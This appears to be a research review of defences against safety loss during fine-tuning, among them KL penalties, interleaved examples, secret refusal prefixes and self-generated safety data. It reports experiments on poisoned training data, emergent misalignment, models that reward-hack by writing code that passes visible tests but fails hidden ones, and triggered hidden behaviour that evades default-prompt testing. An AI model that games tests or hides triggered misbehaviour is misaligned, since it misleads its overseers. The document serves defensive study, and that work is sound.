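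Llama 2 7B Chat was trained on 100 harmful examples and 11 safety examples. The harmful score here is the percentage of harmful test requests that the model answered without a stock refusal phrase.

| Safety examples in training | Prefix in use | Harmful score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 94.91 |
| Plain | No | 34.91 |
| Plain | Yes | 33.09 |
| With prefix | No | 26.18 |
| With prefix | Yes | 3.64 |

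The original model scored 3.27%, so the method restored almost all of its refusals. The third row shows that the prefix has no effect until training has linked it with refusing. The customer's harmful examples have no prefix, so the model can learn to comply without the prefix and still refuse with it.

Safe behavior was strongly but not completely linked to the prefix. Without the prefix, the harmful score was 26.18%, slightly better than with plain safety examples, so the 11 refusals still had some effect on requests in another form. The prefix didn't need to be random tokens, since prefixes written in ordinary language gave scores of 7.27% and 7.64%. Wang, Li and colleagues prefer random tokens partly because users are less likely to guess them and find a way around the link.

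Protection was less complete on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the harmful score was 75.64% without a defence, 60.00% with plain safety examples and 14.91% with the prefix. When the harmful examples were mixed with 1,000 chat summaries, Llama's score was 72.00% without a defence, 22.55% with plain examples and 10.55% with the prefix.

### Later results on poisoned data

Yi and colleagues compared SafeGrad with both 2024 methods. On Gemma 3 4B trained on sentiment classification, harmful scores averaged 11.70% for Lyu and colleagues' method and 15.16% for the secret prefix. Both did better than interleaved refusals without a prefix, but much worse than SafeGrad.

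Both methods weakened as the harmful share of the file grew from 5% to 25%. The score rose from 3.7% to 19.7% with the safety instruction and from 5.0% to 22.5% with the prefix. The safety instruction did better on average than the prefix, even though it needs no safety examples and Lyu and colleagues designed it for harmless files. SafeGrad's much lower scores don't settle whether anchors should match the format of the user's data, because Yi and colleagues did not rewrite its anchors or the test requests to look like sentiment classification.

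### What this suggests for a KL penalty

None of these experiments varies the format of anchors under distribution matching. Eiras and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues, and Wang, Li and colleagues trained on written refusals with cross-entropy. Lyu and colleagues' main method changes only the template. No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare plain and reformatted anchors under a KL penalty, so any lesson for anchoring has to be inferred from these experiments.

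Part of the effect would probably be weaker with a KL penalty. Cross-entropy on refusals teaches the model to refuse more when a prompt has the form of the safety examples, which is why the secret prefix works. A KL penalty only pulls the model back towards its original answers, so it is unlikely to teach the model to refuse more when a prompt has the form of the anchors.

The other part should remain, because a KL penalty measures change only on its own prompts. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) explains that, for small changes, the weights can move a long way with little penalty in directions that barely affect the outputs on those prompts. If a change makes the model comply with news-style requests but doesn't alter its answers to plain ones, plain anchors won't prevent it. Xiao and colleagues' undefended news training seems to have produced roughly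 such a change, since the harmful score rose by 34.2 points on news-style requests and 0.8 on plain ones. But the harmful score is a coarse measure, and the probabilities behind the plain refusals may have shifted enough for a KL penalty to have an effect, even though the model still refused.

Task-data anchors automatically have the right format, and the results for Qi and colleagues' constraint are encouraging. It held the rise in Llama's harmful score to at most 0.6 points in each of the six styles. Although warm-up explained much of the constraint's apparent benefit on chat summaries, it is unlikely to explain this result because Xiao and colleagues describe a constant learning rate. But the constraint also slowed learning. After legal training, Qwen gained 11.5 points on harmless instructions, compared with 29.1 without a defence. The constraint also failed once, when Gemma 3 12B trained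 on Shakespearean English and its harmful score rose by 26.7 points. Because the constraint is not a KL penalty, these results are only indirect evidence.

Reformatting anchors can also cause a problem, because some formats weaken refusals even before fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues gave 36 models the same 50 harmful requests with and without a requested style. Asking for a list raised the average harmful score by 1.5 points, a legal document by 5.1, a news story by 13.4 and Shakespearean English by 28.7. A KL penalty on requests in such a format would preserve any compliance with them, whereas training on written refusals can correct it. With SafeStyle, for instance, Qwen's harmful score on Shakespearean requests ended 50.5 points below the original model's.

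After rewriting the anchors, a provider that uses a KL penalty should check the reference model's answers again. If the model no longer refuses a request, the provider should replace that request or pair it with a written refusal. It would also be sensible to keep each harmful request in both plain and task format, which would add little computation with only ten or so requests. The provider can collect the requests in advance, but it can't rewrite them until it has seen the customer's file.

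## Anchoring on general instructions and other harmless prompts

Fine-tuning can do other damage besides weakening refusals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws and found that it also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code. These included praise of Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced it with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Some datasets cause it more reliably than others. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), insecure code produced it in 28% of the combinations of model and random seed, while reckless medical advice produced it in all 12 models tested.

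The damage appears in answers to ordinary questions, so ordinary instructions are an obvious choice of anchor prompt. A provider can take them from a public collection without gathering harmful requests.

### Five defences compared

In the main comparison, Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B with LoRA on 5,400 bad examples from one of four domains: insecure code, or subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions, each in three formats, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence.

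They also asked 30 held-out questions from the training domain. A high rate of misaligned answers is desirable here, because a good defence should stop the behaviour from spreading while still letting the model learn what is in the file. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* gives the example of a medical school that might need a model to write convincing wrong advice for testing students but stay truthful when grading their answers.

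The KL penalty used the customer's own examples as anchors, with a weight of 0.1. LDIFS penalised changes in the model's hidden states on the same examples. Persona vector steering added a direction associated with "evil" answers to the hidden states during training, so that training would shift the weights less in that direction, and removed it afterwards. Inoculation prompting used training prompts that described the model as an evil assistant. Only the fifth method, interleaving, used examples from outside the customer's data. It added 5% more examples, or about 270, from the harmless part of WildGuardMix, a mostly synthetic public collection of instructions and answers.

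The table shows averages over the four domains, in percent. It includes two variants of interleaving that the sections below explain.

| Defence | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, training domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty on the task data | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Persona vectors | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
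| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |
| Interleaving, original model's answers | 2.4 | 12.9 | 37.2 |

Each score behind these averages comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. For example, the paper reports the result for the KL penalty on legal data with a weight of 0.1 twice, once as 2.21% misaligned answers and once as 2.96%.

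LDIFS made no difference at any weight from 0.01 to 1. It didn't reduce learning in the training domain either, so the penalty was probably too weak.

### What the KL penalty costs

The KL penalty prevented most of the spread. On general questions, misaligned answers fell from 25.29% to 2.21% after training on legal data and from 19.75% to 1.58% after training on medical data. The answers were also far more coherent. But the penalty applies to the same examples the customer wants the model to learn, and misaligned answers in the training domain fell by nearly half.

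The penalty's weight affects how much learning it prevents. In this table, "broad" is the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, and "narrow" is the percentage in the training domain.

| KL weight | Code, broad | Code, narrow | Legal, broad | Legal, narrow | Medical, broad | Medical, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.01 | 51.60 | 25.29 | 22.73 | 19.75 | 51.73 |
| 0.01 | 1.08 | 52.50 | 23.50 | 22.10 | 15.38 | 53.43 |
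| 0.03 | 0.54 | 50.23 | 18.38 | 19.57 | 10.25 | 52.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 25.69 | 2.96 | 9.20 | 1.58 | 35.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 7.46 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 6.60 |

On code, a weight of 0.03 removed most of the broad misalignment and barely reduced learning. No weight did both on legal data. There, the broad misalignment fell sharply only when the model also stopped learning much of the narrow behaviour. A provider therefore can't pick the best weight without knowing what kind of data the customer will send.

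A defence can also reduce broad misalignment just by making the model learn less. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice with many settings. For each pair of domains, the rate of unsafe answers inside the training domain closely predicted the rate outside it, with roughly the same formula for every model. Changing the LoRA rank or the weight decay, which limits the size of the weights, mostly lowered both rates together. Kaczér and colleagues' penalty seems to do more on medical data, where a penalty weight of 0.03 halved the rate of broad misalignment and left the rate on medical questions unchanged. However, the medical rate stayed the same partly because more of the answers were coherent. Among coherent answers to medical questions, the misaligned share fell from 76% to 66%, so the model did learn slightly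 less.

Kaczér and colleagues also tested the defences on harmless tasks. In OpSwap, which they built for this purpose, the model simplifies arithmetic expressions. Level 0 uses the normal operators, level 1 swaps plus and times, and levels 2 and 3 give all four operators new meanings. In FoQA, the model answers Faroese questions about a passage of text. In the last test, they trained the smaller Qwen2.5 3B on GSM8K with reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy in percent.

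| Training | OpSwap 0 | OpSwap 1 | OpSwap 2 | OpSwap 3 | Faroese | GSM8K, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.3 |
| No defence | 37.0 | 30.0 | 34.3 | 37.7 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 48.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| LDIFS | 36.0 | 29.4 | 34.9 | 37.7 | 39.5 | not run |
| Persona vectors | 36.8 | 34.9 | 31.8 | 39.2 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
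| Inoculation prompting | 35.9 | 34.6 | 33.9 | 38.4 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
| Interleaving, random | 35.9 | 28.5 | 35.1 | 38.2 | 40.9 | 91.3 |
| Interleaving, selected | 37.1 | 36.1 | 32.5 | 38.5 | 40.3 | not run |

With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the swapped operators. Yet the penalty did no harm on the Faroese questions, even though the model could not answer any of them before training. The difference probably comes from how likely the new answers are under the reference model. It gives 6 a high probability as the answer to 4 + 2, so the new answer of 8 is a large departure. The Faroese answers are extracts from the passage, and the reference model may already give those words a reasonable probability even when it can't pick the right ones.

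A weight of 0.1 seems too small to explain a complete failure, though. Suppose both parts of the loss average over the same tokens. With KL(reference, tuned), the total loss for one token is lowest when the tuned model gives the customer's token a probability of

(1 + λ × p_ref) / (1 + λ)

where λ is the weight of the penalty. This is at least 0.91 when λ is 0.1. With KL(tuned, reference), the best probability is still about 0.69 even if the reference model gave the customer's token one chance in a million and nearly all the rest to a single other token. In both cases, a fully trained model would prefer the new answer. The penalty may instead have slowed learning so much that one pass through the data was too short, or the training code may have given it more influence than the formula suggests. If so, longer training or a lower weight might help, but these results all use 0.1 and one pass.

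In the reinforcement learning test, which averages three runs, accuracy fell sharply as the weight increased, from 87.7% at a weight of 0.1 to 78.3% at 0.3 and 61.3% at 1. The last figure is below the untrained model's accuracy. Persona vectors did worst on this test, although they had prevented emergent misalignment better than any other method.

### Interleaving random instructions

Random interleaving left learning intact in every test. It reduced broad misalignment almost as much as the KL penalty did, but misaligned answers in the training domain stayed at the level of undefended fine-tuning. The extra examples never contradict the customer's data, so they don't interfere with learning the task the way a penalty on the task data does.

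Interleaving more data can make answers less coherent. With 5% interleaved data, an average of 18.5% of answers to general questions were incoherent, about the same as without a defence. With 20%, the average rose to 29.6%. This also makes the misalignment scores look better than they are, because an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned. For instance, after legal training with 20% interleaved data, only 0.71% of answers were misaligned, but a third were incoherent.

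Too little data didn't work. With 1% extra, or about 54 examples, 10.1% of answers were still misaligned.

### Choosing examples by their loss gap

Kaczér and colleagues developed a method for choosing which instructions to interleave. It adapts Moore and Lewis's 2010 technique for selecting training text by comparing two language models. The aim is to find answers that are likely under an aligned model but not under a misaligned one.

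The provider first trains several misaligned models on purpose. None of them uses data from the domain under test, to imitate a customer whose file the provider has never seen. For the code experiments, the misaligned models came from the legal, medical and security data. Each model then reads every candidate instruction with its answer, and the provider computes the loss on the answer:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log P(token t of the answer, given the instruction and the earlier tokens)

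with the sum running over the answer's T tokens. Averaging this loss over the misaligned models gives L_mis, and the original model gives L_aligned. The score is the relative gap between them:

s = (L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

The small constant ε prevents answers with a very low aligned loss, which are often short, from dominating the ranking.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and three misaligned models have losses of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 on a helpful answer about cooking, so L_mis is 1.2. If L_aligned is 0.8, the score is 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. A one-word answer might have an L_mis of 0.06 and an L_aligned of 0.02. Without ε, it would score 2.0 and rank far above the cooking answer. With ε, it scores 0.04/0.12, or 0.33, and ranks below it. A refusal with an L_mis of 1.5 and an L_aligned of 0.3 would score 1.2/0.4, or 3.0, and rank first.

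Many of the highest-ranked examples were refusals, because misaligned models often fail to refuse where the aligned model would. Kaczér and colleagues noticed that the refusals made answers to general questions less coherent, so they removed any answer with a word such as "sorry", "apologize" or "cannot" among its first ten words. They then interleaved the highest-scoring examples that remained.

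With 5% extra data, using selected examples instead of random ones lowered misaligned answers from 2.2% to 1.0% and incoherent answers from 18.5% to 13.4%. The advantage in coherence grew with the amount of data. At 20% extra data, selected examples led to 12.8% incoherent answers, compared with 29.6% for random ones. At 1%, selection hardly helped, and 9.6% of answers were still misaligned.

The results for Qwen2.5 32B are less favourable. With random interleaving, 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% with selection and 2.8% with the KL penalty. When Kaczér and colleagues kept the refusals in the selected set, it did worse than random examples on three of the four domains. After legal training, for example, 13.77% of answers were misaligned when the set included refusals, 4.01% when they were removed, and 3.21% when random examples were used instead. Teaching a model to refuse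 evidently does little to preserve its answers to ordinary questions, so the refusals that work best against harmful requests may be a poor choice against emergent misalignment.

The selected examples may be useful for some reason other than the gap between aligned and misaligned models. The score divides by the aligned model's loss, so it also favours answers the original model might have written, and that alone could explain the better coherence.

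Other harmless data may work better than general instructions. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular artistic tastes, which also causes emergent misalignment. They interleaved 1% to 33% of either harmless instructions or self-reports, in which a model answers questions about itself. The self-reports reduced misalignment more than the instructions did, on average across four tests that included truthfulness and willingness to sabotage oversight. They compared the two on only one model and dataset.

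### Using the original model's answers

Kaczér and colleagues also tested a variant that kept the random WildGuardMix instructions but replaced the answers with new ones from the original model. This variant is the closest to distribution matching. Training on the original model's answers matches a KL penalty on average, so adding 5% of such examples acts roughly like a KL penalty on general instructions with a weight of 0.05.

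Broad misalignment fell to 2.4%, about as low as with the dataset's answers, and incoherent answers fell from 18.5% to 12.9%. This variant looks better in the paper's main table, which lists its results with 20% extra data beside the other variants' results with 5%. On the 32B model, the benefit for coherence was much larger. Training with the original model's answers left only 1.8% of responses incoherent, compared with 7.4% for the dataset's answers and 7.7% without a defence. Both kinds of data led to misaligned responses about 5% of the time.

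Anchoring on general instructions and applying a KL penalty to the task data both keep the model close to the original, and both reduced broad misalignment to about 2% on the 7B model. The KL penalty nearly halved learning in the training domain, while anchoring on general instructions didn't reduce it at all. This suggests that much of the lost learning comes from applying the penalty to the task data. However, Kaczér and colleagues never computed a KL penalty on the general instructions, so the two approaches also differ in method and weight.

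Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, come closer to the missing experiment. They fine-tuned models under the system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a user's request) "You are a helpful assistant" and anchored them under the default prompt, which has no added system message. In one experiment, the models learned to mention goblins in their answers. In the other, they learned reward hacking, here meaning writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues compared a KL(reference, tuned) penalty with interleaving the original model's answers, which they call replay. The table shows how often the learned behaviour appeared, in percent, under the training prompt and averaged over other prompts.

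| Model | Defence | Goblins, training prompt | Goblins, other prompts | Reward hacking, training prompt | Reward hacking, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None | 56.0 | 39.4 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | KL penalty | 61.0 | 4.5 | 74.2 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | Replay | 62.7 | 4.0 | 85.1 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 60.1 | 50.5 | 87.9 | 87.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | KL penalty | 64.0 | 6.1 | 86.7 | 24.5 |
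| Llama 3.1 8B | Replay | 64.7 | 5.4 | 86.7 | 25.0 |

Replay and the KL penalty worked almost equally well, as expected. Neither prevented the model from learning the behaviour under the training prompt. The protection carried over from the default prompt to a wide range of system prompts, most of which were not anchors, though less completely for reward hacking in Llama.

Zhao and colleagues also directly compared two places for the penalty, using reinforcement learning on programming problems with a grader that the model could cheat. Ordinary training raised accuracy under the training prompt from 38.0% to 45.4%, but the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers. With a weight of 0.05, a penalty on the training prompt stopped the cheating and left accuracy at 40.7%, while a penalty of the same weight on the default prompt cut cheating to 0.2% and kept accuracy at 44.2%. The accuracy figures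 vary by several points between runs, but the default-prompt penalty also did better under all three other prompts. This supports anchoring outside the customer's task, where the penalty interferes less with learning.

### When good examples are not enough

*Selective Generalization* reports that mixing in good examples failed. Its experiment trained Qwen3 8B on harmful medical advice and used about 300 helpful, honest and harmless answers to preserve alignment. Mixing these answers into the training data made the model slightly less aligned on general questions. Giving them more weight improved alignment, but the model then learned less of the medical task. A KL penalty on the same answers worked better than mixing them in.

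Mixing worked for Kaczér and colleagues with only about 270 added examples, so the number of examples can't explain why it didn't work here. The answers are a more likely cause. They came from a dataset, not from the model, as one of the post's authors explains in a reply to a reader. The dataset was made to show people's preferences between pairs of answers, so some were good only in comparison with an even worse one. Cross-entropy teaches the model to copy such answers, whereas a KL penalty still uses the original model's probabilities as its target.

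This fits the results of Zhao and colleagues, where replay matched the KL penalty once the answers came from the original model. Mixing in a more varied set of safety examples also worked better than mixing in the original 300. But the measurements also differ. *Selective Generalization* counted any answer scoring below 80 out of 100 as misaligned, whereas Kaczér and colleagues used a threshold of 30, so mild changes that the first study detected would not appear in the second.

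### Prompts close to the harmful data

General anchors protect some prompts much better than others. In a second experiment, *Selective Generalization* trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked for confirmation. The model got better at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers, including some on other subjects. To prevent this, the researchers applied a KL penalty on examples in which the assistant corrected a false claim about a capital city. This looked promising overall, although the results varied widely over six runs. But only examples about greatest common divisors stopped the model from confirming wrong answers on that subject.

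A simplified experiment in the same post isolates this effect. The model learned to assign colours to points by a rule that depended on a trigger word. The researchers then reversed the colours for words such as "happy" and "joyful", and accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero. Adding correct examples with five words from one other category often restored accuracy on further categories. Words for negative emotions, which are close in meaning to the reversed category, were the hardest to protect. The experiment used ordinary training on correct answers rather than a KL penalty, but the same difficulty could arise with either because similar prompts tend to change together.

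Dubiński and colleagues show how badly this can mislead a provider. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's answers to general questions were misaligned. They then asked the same questions with a system prompt that required the answer as a Python string, which resembles the format of the training data. Misaligned answers rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1, even when only 20% of the data was insecure code.

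GPT-4.1 wrote the answers in the helpful conversations, so for that model the mix approximates a KL penalty on general prompts. The mix has four ordinary examples for every harmful one, which is about 80 times as many, relative to the harmful data, as Kaczér and colleagues' 5%. It preserved the original behaviour on plain questions but not on questions in the format of the harmful data. Sampling answers from the original model doesn't solve this problem, because none of the anchors has that format.

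A shared subject can have the same effect as a shared format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but when the researchers changed the setting of a question about boredom from a road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

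Zhao and colleagues present the same outcome as a benefit. Their penalty confines a learned behaviour to the training prompt, which is useful if the customer wants a quirk in one setting only. They also report that, with the penalty, a model with a hidden trigger misbehaves less without the trigger and about as often with it. If the behaviour is harmful, the customer can still elicit it with the training prompt, and a provider that tests only under the default prompt will miss it. Kaczér and colleagues average their scores over three formats, so their results could hide the same problem. A provider that interleaves general instructions should test the resulting model with prompts that copy the format and subject of the customer's file.

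The reinforcement learning experiment is an exception, since cheating also nearly disappeared under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest this happened because reinforcement learning can only reward what the model already tries. If the penalty makes cheating so rare that the model never tries it during training, there is nothing to reinforce. Fine-tuning on written answers, by contrast, teaches the behaviour directly.

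Training on harmless data after the harmful data removed more of the hidden behaviour than mixing the two. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. With the Python prompt, only 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, although this was still about ten times the rate without the prompt. The second stage used more examples than the first, which is a lot to add to every customer's fine-tuning job.

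### After the penalty ends

Anchoring a model until it has learned the task safely, then training it normally, may not prevent broad misalignment. Soligo and colleagues studied emergent misalignment under a KL penalty in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (ICLR, 2026). As Kaczér and colleagues summarise the result, the penalty suppressed broad misalignment, but a minimal amount of further training without it was enough for the misalignment to spread. Soligo and colleagues' explanation is that general misalignment is more stable than misalignment in one domain and needs a smaller change to the weights. The penalty keeps the misalignment narrow, and ordinary training then makes it general.

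This seems to conflict with work on subliminal learning, where Yanagisawa and colleagues got the best results by applying a penalty only during the first pass. But the traits and data are very different. Their model picked up a preference for an animal as a side effect of learning number sequences, and it could do that task without the preference. Bad medical advice teaches the harmful behaviour in every example, so the pressure to generalise it continues throughout training. For data of that kind, it is safer to keep using the anchors until the end of the run, and to use them again if the customer trains the same model further.

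### Harmless prompts and refusals

None of these experiments shows that anchoring on general instructions preserves refusals. Kaczér and colleagues tested models on open-ended questions, which a model should answer helpfully, and did not measure how often the models complied with harmful requests. Fine-tuning can damage either behavior without damaging the other. Pham and colleagues found that anchoring on answers to harmless instructions reduced compliance with harmful requests less than anchoring on refusals did.

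Some safety training methods depend on harmless anchor prompts having only a limited effect on how the model responds to harmful ones. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a model to refuse more harmful requests and adds a KL penalty towards its earlier behaviour on harmless prompts only, so that it doesn't start refusing ordinary requests but can still change on harmful ones. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) uses a similar penalty on harmless prompts and answers for the same reason. If such anchors strongly preserved a model's response to harmful requests, they would interfere with this training.

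The direction of the change may matter, since safety training strongly pushes a model to change its responses to harmful requests, while fine-tuning on a customer's harmless file does not. Anchors that can't stop a deliberate change might still prevent an accidental one. But a provider worried about both emergent misalignment and lost refusals has little reason to use only harmless prompts, because including ten or so harmful requests adds almost nothing to the cost.

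## Anchoring on prompts the model writes itself

The most suitable harmful requests for a model's anchor set may be the ones used to train it to refuse. Alssum and colleagues replayed examples from a model's own safety training and kept harmful scores low. But companies rarely publish their safety data, even when they publish a model's weights, so a company that fine-tunes someone else's open model needs a substitute. In Fang and colleagues' method, GR-SAP, the model writes the substitute data itself.

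### How GR-SAP builds its data

GR-SAP relies on the fact that language models memorise part of their training data. Earlier work found that the chat template can draw out text resembling a model's safety and instruction data. Fang and colleagues also controlled the subject of that text. They listed 38 categories of harm, such as theft and privacy violation. For each category, they told the model that it had refused a request of this kind and asked it to repeat the request. They sampled 512 queries per category, or 19,456 in all, and then had the model answer them as if a user had sent them.

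Three filters remove weak queries. One discards the 5% that a small separate model finds most predictable and the 5% it finds least predictable. The others remove near-duplicates and queries that have little to do with their category. A classifier, WildGuard, then checks the answers. When it marks an answer as unsafe, the model that wrote it gets the request again, with a note that the request is harmful and an instruction to refuse it. The new answer replaces the old one. Generating and processing the data took about 13 minutes per model on one GPU, and a provider can reuse the data for every customer.

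One training example in ten then comes from this set. Fewer than a tenth of the first answers were unsafe, but Fang and colleagues sample revised answers more often, so that half of the synthetic examples have one if enough exist. A run with 7,168 examples would contain about 717 synthetic ones, 358 of them with revised answers.

Only the unrevised half is anchoring in the usual sense, because its targets are the reference model's normal answers. The revised answers can be very different from the model's normal answers.

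### Safer than before fine-tuning

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five harmless tasks: two sets of mathematics problems, sentence completion, pronoun resolution and medical exam questions. They ran each experiment three times and used WildGuard to score the answers to four public sets of safety test queries. The table shows average harmful scores (%). Aegis and BeaverTails are public safety datasets, which also made up 10% of the training data when they were used.

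| Model | Before fine-tuning | Task data only | With GR-SAP | With Aegis | With BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 2.53 | 14.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.73 | 6.28 | 0.58 | 3.62 | 31.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.39 | 16.41 | 10.70 | 11.78 | 42.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.25 | 45.54 | 13.68 | 12.81 | 43.42 |

Fine-tuning on task data alone raised Llama 3's score by 2.55 points. With GR-SAP, the score ended 5.70 points lower than that, which is 3.15 points below its level before fine-tuning, so the method does more than preserve the original behaviour. Task accuracy usually changed by less than a point. The main exception was Mistral, which lost 9.3 points on pronoun resolution and 4.2 on medical questions, though its results on both varied widely between runs.

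The low scores may partly reflect fitting to the WildGuard classifier during training, because WildGuard both selected the answers to revise and scored the final models. Fang and colleagues compared WildGuard with Llama Guard 3 only before fine-tuning. The two classifiers ranked the models similarly, but Mistral's score was 37.25% with one and 23.60% with the other.

Fang and colleagues also did not measure refusals of harmless requests, which is a larger gap. One query that Llama 3 wrote asks for a vivid description of a murder scene for a crime novel. The model agreed to help, and they present this as a safety failure, although many people would consider the request reasonable. Training the model to refuse such requests could lower its harmful score but also make it less useful. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, training on written refusals had a severe effect of this kind on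 Mistral even with harmless requests in the mix, whereas GR-SAP's queries all concern a category of harm.

The five tasks also contained no poisoned data, so the results show that GR-SAP can prevent accidental damage, but not that it works when a customer includes harmful examples in the fine-tuning data.

### Compared with the original safety data

OLMo 2 is the only one of the four models with public training data, so it allows a direct comparison between the original safety data and synthetic data. Mixing in the original data gave an average harmful score of 0.60%, and mixing in synthetic data gave 0.50%. The difference is one answer in a thousand, about the same as the variation between runs, so the result is best treated as a tie. The comparison slightly favours the original data, because two of its three source collections, WildGuard and WildJailbreak, also supplied test requests. Fine-tuning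 also did so little damage to OLMo 2 that there was not much for either dataset to prevent.

Fang and colleagues also measured how closely the synthetic data, before any filtering or revision, resembles the original. They used MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Similarity of queries | Similarity of answers |
|---|---|---|
| GR-SAP | 0.455 | 0.646 |
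| Aegis | 0.316 | 0.219 |
| BeaverTails | 0.309 | 0.265 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.252 | 0.249 |

The synthetic data is clearly the closest. Fang and colleagues call the difference in queries minimal, but a score of 0.455 is hard to describe as minimal. Their theoretical argument depends on this claim because it splits the divergence from the original data into one part for queries and another for answers. Similarity is also a poor predictor of protection. Aegis and BeaverTails have nearly the same scores, but on OLMo 2 one led to 2.53% harmful answers and the other to 14.01%.

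Raising the share of synthetic data from 10% to 30% increased Llama 3's harmful score on WildJailbreak, a set that includes disguised harmful requests, from 0.86% to 8.07% after training on GSM8K and from 0.62% to 4.54% after training on MATH, a set of harder problems. Both scores are still below the 10.50% that the model scored before fine-tuning, but the increase is surprising because a larger share of anchors should hold the model closer to its target. Fang and colleagues suggest that the extra data adds noise. There may also have been too few revised answers in the filtered set. At 30%, a run of 7,168 examples needs about 1,075 of them to keep the balance between revised and unrevised answers. With fewer, the model would train on a larger proportion of its own unrevised answers, which protect it much less.

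### Choosing prompts and repairing answers

An ablation separates the effect of the self-written queries from that of the revised answers. The table shows average harmful scores (%) over the five tasks.

| Synthetic data | Llama 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 0.95 |
| Unprocessed queries and answers | 5.91 | 0.55 |
| After the three query filters | 5.99 | 0.57 |
| Filtered, unsafe answers dropped | 4.99 | 0.55 |
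| Filtered, unsafe answers revised | 0.58 | 0.50 |

On Llama 3, the unprocessed data lowered the harmful score by only 0.37 points, which is less than the variation between runs. Filtering the queries made no clear difference, and dropping unsafe answers helped a little. Revising those answers instead of dropping them accounts for 4.41 points of the 5.70-point total improvement. Most of GR-SAP's benefit on this model therefore comes from correcting the reference model rather than matching it. Revision also adds many more of the requests that the model first answered unsafely, since these make up about half of the synthetic examples. The ablation does not show how much of the gain comes from training on those requests more often.

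OLMo 2 answered almost every test request safely before fine-tuning, and training it on its own unprocessed answers was enough to restore that level of safety.

It is less clear why the unprocessed data didn't at least return Llama 3 to its original 3.73%. This may be because GR-SAP trains on a single sampled answer per query, whereas Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept the same model close to its starting point by matching its logits. A KL penalty on the same self-written queries would test this explanation, but Fang and colleagues did not try one.

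Other researchers have independently found that a model's own answers need correcting. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They had a frozen copy of each model answer harmful and harmless prompts from a public dataset, then trained the model on the answers, with no customer task involved. Their safety score averages the rates of harmful answers on three test sets and the rate of refusals on harmless requests, so lower is better. Qwen3 8B scored 19.6% before training and 21.3% after training on its own filtered answers. The score fell to 4.5% when they added an instruction to refuse before each harmful prompt given to the frozen copy, then left that instruction out during training.

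Selection alone has so little effect in that experiment because the filter keeps mostly prompts that the model already handles well. Lee and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely 80% of the time passes with a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, while one that it answers safely 50% of the time passes with a probability of only 0.03. GR-SAP's filter checks only one answer per query but has the same bias.

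Lee and colleagues also derive how far a correction has to move the model. Suppose the reference model answers a prompt safely with probability α. The closest distribution with only safe answers is the reference model's own, with the unsafe answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. Its KL divergence from the reference model is −log α, and any other safe target r is further away:

KL(r, reference) = −log α + KL(r, rescaled reference)

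The smallest possible correction is 0.05 when α is 0.95, so matching the model is almost the same as correcting it. The minimum rises to 1.61 when α is 0.2, and an anchor that holds the model to its original answers then works directly against the correction.

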